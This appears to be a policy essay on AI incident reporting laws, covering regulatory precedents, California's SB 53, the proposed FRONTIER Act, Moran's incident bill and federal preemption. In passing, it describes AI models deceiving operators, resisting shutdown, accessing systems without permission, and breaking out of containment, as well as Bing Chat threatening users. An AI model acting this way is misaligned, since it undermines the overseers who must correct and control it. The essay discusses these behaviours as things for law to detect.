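Supporters of incident reporting most often cite the example of aviation. NASA runs a confidential system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to which pilots and others report safety incidents. It began in 1976, two years after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach weeks before. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

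The case shows how a shared report of a near-miss could prevent an accident. Pilots find it easier to be candid with NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. But the FAA was already an experienced regulator with detailed rules when the reporting system began. The system's history is therefore better evidence that reports help correct existing rules than that they help a government write its first ones.

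Under a 1986 law, American factories report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell substantially over the following decade. Much of the pressure to reduce them came from publicity, since residents, journalists and the companies' own managers could compare factories. Factories often estimate their own releases, so some of the fall may reflect changes in the estimates rather than in actual releases. The inventory is stronger evidence that disclosure changes companies' behaviour than that it improves later rules.

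The Toxic Substances Control Act shows the risk of relying on a reporting duty alone. It requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, which the agency uses to set priorities and prepare regulations. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $25,000 a day. But when the agency offered an amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 previously undisclosed studies, according to Coglianese and colleagues. Some companies said the rules had been unclear. Until then, the agency had been setting its priorities without thousands of studies it was entitled to.

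Hidden information can also lead a regulator to the wrong decision. When the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell Oraflex in the United States, it did not disclose overseas deaths associated with the drug. The regulator had the power to refuse approval, but it approved the drug without this information. Oraflex had reportedly caused about 50 American deaths by the time the company withdrew it, and the company later pleaded guilty.

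A regulator needs legal authority as well as good information. The FDA eventually gathered strong evidence that tobacco companies controlled nicotine levels, and it wrote a rule. In 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding that Congress had excluded tobacco from the agency's jurisdiction.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the strongest precedent against collecting information before setting rules. It required a 50 per cent cut in the use of CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the layer, and set up a panel to work out how industry could achieve it. The rule led companies to share information, because they all now had to find substitutes and so had a reason to pool their expertise on the panel. The use of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually fell by more than 95 per cent.

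These cases suggest that reporting works best for revealing what companies already know, such as test results or the details of an accident. Reporting gives companies much less reason to discover how to fix a problem. Coglianese and colleagues note that a company may prefer not to know about solutions if knowing would bring pressure to make costly changes. If nobody yet knows how to contain a powerful AI agent reliably, a firm requirement to contain it may produce more useful research than a requirement to describe current methods.

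### Has reported information changed an AI rule?

California is probably the clearest case. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Nine months later, Bommasani and colleagues reported that the evidence of serious risk had grown, relying heavily on what the companies had published about their own models. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong enough at cyberattacks to pass an early-warning threshold.

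California enacted SB 53 about three months after the report. The companies' voluntary disclosures therefore helped make the case for a law requiring disclosure. It is hard to tell how much they helped, because legislators had also learned from a failed bill and many other people were trying to influence them.

The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 followed a similar pattern, coming days after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. So far, the incidents of 2026 have led mainly to investigations, proposals and guidance. Legislatures rarely act within a few months, so this is not strong evidence against collecting information. But nobody can yet point to a detailed AI rule that regular reports to a government have clearly improved.

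### Delay

Calls for more evidence have often been a way to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how companies in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and argued that it was too soon to act. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, when a single line was added. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the tobacco and energy industries at length but take care not to accuse AI companies of similar motives.

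Delay can happen even if everyone is honest, because some dangers leave little evidence until they cause a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to discount warnings. A government that counted only past harms would have judged the shuttle safe before that flight.

Casper and colleagues use this history to argue for reporting duties now. They criticize the view that governments should have good evidence before they require anything, which differs from requiring reports to get that evidence.

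Still, a legislature could pass a reporting law and then cite the need to study the reports as a reason to do nothing else. Stephenson calls the general problem "paralysis by analysis". Delay starts to do some harm as soon as an alternative appears better than the current policy, even if further study might reveal a better one still. The government can best guard against this by deciding in advance when it will review the reports and which findings would lead it to act. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend a concrete plan for analysing disclosed information and basing decisions on it.

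### Selective reporting

Companies have reasons to report good news and leave out bad news. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes sent users aggressive and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problem, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report on what had gone wrong, though one could have helped other researchers.

Coglianese and colleagues explain that a whole industry may stay quiet because information from one company can help a regulator impose rules on all of them. A company speaks up when it expects to gain from doing so, perhaps because it can reduce a risk more cheaply than its competitors. They therefore advise regulators to look for a willing source before compelling anyone. A company that faces a compulsory demand tends to answer only the exact question, while a cooperative one will explain the background and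 answer follow-up questions.

This is a serious argument for the American testing agreements, which give officials regular contact with developers' staff. It also supports keeping some conversations confidential, since a company may not want its competitors to know what it tells the government. But the companies most willing to talk may not be typical, and a regulator that hears only from volunteers learns little about the developers that worry it most. Coglianese and colleagues accept that a regulator can use both voluntary and compulsory methods, and think it is better to start with compulsion when a problem is urgent or no company is likely to cooperate.

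A duty to report can also create records that would not otherwise exist. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues argue that companies will keep avoiding such records unless the law requires them. Courts could then compare a company's records with its competitors' records, and a careless company would stand out.

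However, Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results of safety tests. A law that requires developers to report results therefore has to require the tests too. To catch false or incomplete reports, Kolt and colleagues suggest independent auditors approved by regulators, and penalties for companies that misreport deliberately or negligently. In the decision example, these measures account for most of the value of reporting, but legislators have removed them from American bills more often than any other part.

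### Unread reports

Governments already hold many documents that nobody has studied properly, and more reports could add to them. Stephenson explains that this happens even when officials are dedicated, because the official who studies a difficult report bears most of the effort, while the benefits of a better decision go to the public. A larger budget helps, but some of the money will go to work that officials find more rewarding. If several agencies share responsibility for an issue, each may leave the research to the others. This is a particular risk for the American incident practices, under which three agencies invite the same reports.

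Kolt and colleagues set four conditions for any government body that receives the information. It must be able to keep the information secure, have the expertise to understand it, have the authority and resources to act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially. They think several bodies could share the work, with cybersecurity agencies receiving the reports on hacking and biosecurity agencies those on biological risk.

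Some of the information would also go to people outside government. Only officials would see details of how a company trains its models and of its planned training runs. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. Having more readers would make it more likely that somebody noticed a problem, but it would also create more opportunities for leaks.

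How much governments ask for also matters. Kolt and colleagues list 15 items that developers could report about cybersecurity alone, several of them with multiple parts. Stephenson's approach suggests that officials should ask for an item only if they can name a decision that the answer might change, which could shorten the list. By that standard, it is easier to justify asking for the results of a test for dangerous abilities than for a complete list of a company's networking equipment.

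Critics also speak of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publication reduces this danger, because journalists, researchers and campaigners can act on a document that officials have ignored. Confidential reports lack this safeguard, since only the recipients can read them. A government that can't pay for enough expert staff to review such reports should ask for less information in them.

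### Licensing

Some opponents of reporting suspect that it is the first step towards licences for training or releasing models, and several supporters have openly described that path. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out how rules could develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and in time they might need approval before starting, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also decide whether to authorise the release of risky models, and companies that didn't comply could lose access to advanced chips.

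Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues told the White House in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)* that regulators needed more visibility into frontier AI. They added that developers might in future need a licence to release frontier models, and perhaps even to develop them.

Casper and colleagues reply that reporting doesn't automatically lead to licensing. Lawmakers would have to decide separately to require licences, and they would do so only if the information persuaded them. The paper argues that it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information because it might change people's minds.

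That answer is good in principle, but it understates how much reporting helps a government that later wants to introduce licensing, which would by then have a list of companies, legal definitions and trained staff. Coglianese and colleagues argue that the more regulators know about what companies can do, the better they can design and justify strict requirements. A developer that opposes licensing under any circumstances therefore has a reason to oppose reporting.

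But a company doesn't avoid restrictions just because the government lacks a reporting law, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found in June 2026.

Information can also lead to lighter rules. Suppose the government in the decision example believed that 40 per cent of models were dangerous. Without reports, it would apply the strict rule to all 100 models, with an average loss of 26. With honest reports, it could apply the light rule to the 56 models that raised no alarm, including 48 of the 60 safe ones. The average loss would then fall to 18. The developers of safe models would gain most from the reports.

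### Speed

AI may change faster than a government can learn about it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, and classes only four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

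The release of a dangerous model is one of the five. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and its files fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once copies exist, no government can prove to another that it has deleted them all. With a reporting law, officials might learn exactly what had happened but still have no way to undo it.

Training methods are also improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. A government that spent a year collecting reports and another year writing a rule could end up with a compute threshold that dangerous models no longer reached. Barnett also warns that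 governments may not recognise a point of no return when they reach it.

Society had more time to settle the rules for earlier technologies. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

Governments need some information to keep later options open. For example, the regime that Barnett analyses depends on governments knowing where the large collections of AI chips are. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have collected that information for the United States. People who want to learn before regulating and people who fear that the time to regulate is running out could both support such a rule.

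They would still disagree about what to do in the meantime, and the decision example gives some guidance on that. When the probability of danger is 20 per cent, the government loses nothing by keeping the light rule while it waits for reports, because it would have chosen that rule anyway. At 40 per cent, the loss per model is 40 under the light rule and 26 under the strict rule, so keeping the light rule adds 14 to the loss for each model released during the wait. The government should then start with the strict rule and relax it for models that are cleared by verified reports. It has even more reason to do so if the harm would be permanent, as with a dangerous model whose weights anyone can copy.

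## What Congress could change

Congress could pass a law giving the federal government a right to information about frontier models. A president could not revoke that right by order, as President Trump did with an earlier one in January 2025. Members of both parties have proposed bills to do this, but none had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ a good deal in what information they would require and who would receive it.

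### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required a developer with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in yearly revenue to report a critical safety incident within 15 days to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model and failure of its safeguards would all have counted as incidents, even if nobody was hurt. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the centre, ten times its current budget.

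On 23 July the two members and four co-sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the information, and its duties increase with the size of the company:

- Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.
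- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Every three months it would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

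Companies in the second and third groups would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. The Under Secretary would publish a list of these companies. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it.

Two of the bill's less noticed provisions would give the government information it has no right to now. A company could redact what it published, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. A company that released a model only to confidential partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could delay publishing its report, but would have to give it to the Under Secretary by the time of the release. The EU's duties may not apply to such a closed preview, in which case American law would be ahead on this point.

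The bill is weaker on follow-up. An incident report has to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment of one of the largest companies after an incident, but could not subpoena records or witnesses. The bill provides no money beyond registration fees and leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

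It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its internal use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could bypass this procedure to restrict a model on that ground. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. Officials who wanted to repeat June's action against Anthropic might therefore have to explain themselves, although they could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

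### Moran's bill and the Senate bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill in June that deals only with incidents and warning signs. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he thought a separate bill would have a better chance of support from both parties.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give companies seven days to send the Commerce Department a detailed report. They would have to report any model that tried to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, and any theft of model weights or attempt with a credible chance of success. They would also have to report some dangerous abilities that had not yet caused an incident, such as helping people make biological weapons or, in some cases, speeding up AI research. A near-miss would count if only luck had prevented serious harm.

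The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities, so an efficient model trained with less compute would not automatically be exempt. The department could also subpoena documents and witnesses, and fine a company up to $2 million a day. It would have to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent reports within 48 hours.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests, some of them classified, would look for risks including loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part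 before deploying a model, and the department could ask for training data, code and weights, which is more direct access than any other proposal would give the government.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) also aims to enable testing before release. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, and it defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks, with no compute threshold.

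| Proposal | What the government would receive | Who would receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Incident reports within 15 days, audit results | CAISI | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, internal-use summaries, unredacted documents, assessments | New Under Secretary of Commerce | In committee in September 2026; not passed |
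| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of incidents, near-misses and dangerous abilities within seven days | Commerce Department | Proposed in June 2026; not passed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Access to models for testing, and materials on request | Energy Department | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |

### Preemption

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

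The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws, such as those on fraud.

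The sponsors intend this to displace the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state might argue that the word "new" excludes duties already in force when Congress acted. A court would probably reject that argument, because the bill forbids states from adopting such laws and also forbids them to "enforce" them.

Timing is a bigger problem. The ban would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the three states could lose their right to reports that day, and developers might not have to report incidents to any American regulator until the federal system opened, possibly as late as 28 August. Safety frameworks, audits and the registry would not be due until March 2028. Congress could prevent this gap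 in incident reporting by delaying the ban until the federal system was working.

### What would be lost and gained

The table compares the three state laws with the FRONTIER Act.

| Information | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | No report, unless deception raises catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours |
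| Risks from internal use | Summary to California every three months | Summary to the Under Secretary every three months |
| Text that a company redacts | Company keeps it | Under Secretary receives it |
| Judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months, for the largest companies |
| Protection for employees who report danger | California and Illinois | None |

The federal government would gain much more than the states would lose. The states define an incident so narrowly that none of 2026's known breakouts clearly met the definition, so they would give up a right to reports they seldom expect to receive. Federal officials also have access to the classified knowledge needed to interpret some of these reports. A developer that wanted to send its internal-use summaries less often would need the Under Secretary's agreement, whereas in California it only has to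 inform the state.

State officials might keep some access. The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and to sue companies that broke the rules. But the opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an administration that disliked state involvement could choose not to write them.

State whistleblower protections would probably survive in part, because the bill bans state rules on what a developer discloses, and a rule against punishing employees doesn't govern disclosure. But SB 53 also protects staff who report breaches of SB 53 itself, and that protection would have little effect if California could no longer enforce the rest of the law.

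The largest loss under the FRONTIER Act would be the states' ability to improve their laws. California could now respond to the Hugging Face attack by widening its definition of an incident, as OpenAI and others have urged. The Act would prevent this, and only federal officials could correct mistakes in the new rules.

The bill probably errs in keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations and letting the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. It would therefore not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Even with its better definition of an incident, it would also not cover the Hugging Face attack if Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right about the threshold.

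Moran's bill avoids this trade-off because it displaces no state reporting duty. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the department had designated the models involved. The bill exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, but that exemption arguably would not apply to OpenAI's hacking test. Moran's bill would give the government more information about incidents than the FRONTIER Act would. It would not require regular filings or audits, so the two bills would work best together.

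### Compelled speech

A reporting law makes a company speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have generally allowed laws that make businesses state plain facts about what they sell, but they are more suspicious of laws that demand opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated the rule as compelled speech even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

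A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion of the same kind. The government could reply that it has a much stronger interest in knowing about weapons, hacking and loss of control than about the lawful content that the California rule concerned. Incident reports would be easier to defend in court, because they resemble the reports that drug companies make about side effects. The duty to publish risk assessments is probably the part of the FRONTIER Act most open to legal challenge.

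If a court struck down that duty, the ban on state laws might remain, because the bill does not tie one to the other. The United States could then have less disclosure than before Congress acted. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the bill that ends the ban if a court strikes down the federal duties.

### Secrets and the security of the files

Companies worry that the government will leak their trade secrets or use their reports against them. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and freedom of information law exempts confidential business information. Congress could easily close two gaps in the FRONTIER Act. The Act explicitly exempts the independent assessments from freedom of information law, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. It also doesn't protect copies sent to state attorneys general from state public-records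 laws, which Moran's bill would do.

Moran's bill goes further: nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government could use it "to regulate" that company, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The June draft had a similar clause. These limits should make companies more candid, and investigators could still bring a case with evidence they found independently. But the limit on regulation fits badly with the argument for collecting information before writing detailed rules, because a company could claim that any later rule based on its reports was unlawful. Congress could keep the ban on using a report to punish the company that sent it, while stating that officials may use what they learn to write general rules.

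Secure storage is harder to guarantee. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held chemical plants' security assessments. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken any assessments but warned the plants that the files might have been exposed. A collection of reports on how AI agents escape, or on which models can help make a weapon, would be at least as attractive to hackers.

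The risk depends heavily on what the government collects. A stolen list of incident dates would do little damage, while stolen weights would give the thief the model. The objection is therefore strongest against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, though the Energy Department could address much of it by testing models on the developers' own computers. The FRONTIER Act allows only staff with a specific need to know to see incident reports, which protects more against leaks than against hacking.

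### Duplicate reports and smaller companies

From January 2027, a company whose model caused a serious incident could have to report it to the EU's AI Office, California, New York and Illinois, all with different forms and some with different deadlines. Reporting is even more fragmented in cybersecurity, where in 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies.

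The FRONTIER Act would reduce the four recipients in this example to two, the AI Office and the Under Secretary. This is the best practical argument for preemption. Moran's bill would add a fifth recipient, and if Congress passed both bills, a company might have to report the same event to the Commerce Department twice. But governments can also reduce duplication by accepting the same form. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal report in place of its own, and the Under Secretary could design the federal form to match the EU's.

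The sponsors say they have protected smaller companies by tying the heavier duties to size. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described a bill that lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The lightest duties have no revenue test, but training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours if one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million, and a company that can pay for it can also afford to file incident reports.

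The objection has more force in one case. The definition of a frontier model counts compute from the original training as well as any later fine-tuning, so a start-up could arguably become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to slightly adapt someone else's very large open model. The Under Secretary or Congress should clarify that only the company's own compute counts, or set a minimum for the adaptation.

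### Who supports a federal law

The leading developers have moved towards federal rules. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Companies have an interest in replacing several state laws with one federal law, but OpenAI later asked for a stronger SB 53, which suggests that it wants more than preemption. Anthropic prefers a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Under Secretary could not adopt under the FRONTIER Act.

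President Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But his administration wants to stop state AI laws, so it would have a reason to support a bill that preempted those laws and imposed modest federal duties.

Many state officials object to that bargain. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the proposed ten-year ban. The June draft also met resistance, even though its ban was shorter. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

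The summer's incidents made more members of Congress willing to act but did not produce a vote. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the act, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, by the end of September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs.

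Democrats won the elections and are set to control both chambers from January, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. A Democratic majority may want stronger duties and less preemption than the FRONTIER Act contains. But it would still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. A federal reporting law in early 2027 therefore looks possible but unlikely.

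The change of majority will affect what the government can learn much sooner than any bill will. In August, House Democrats could only write letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena both companies' records.
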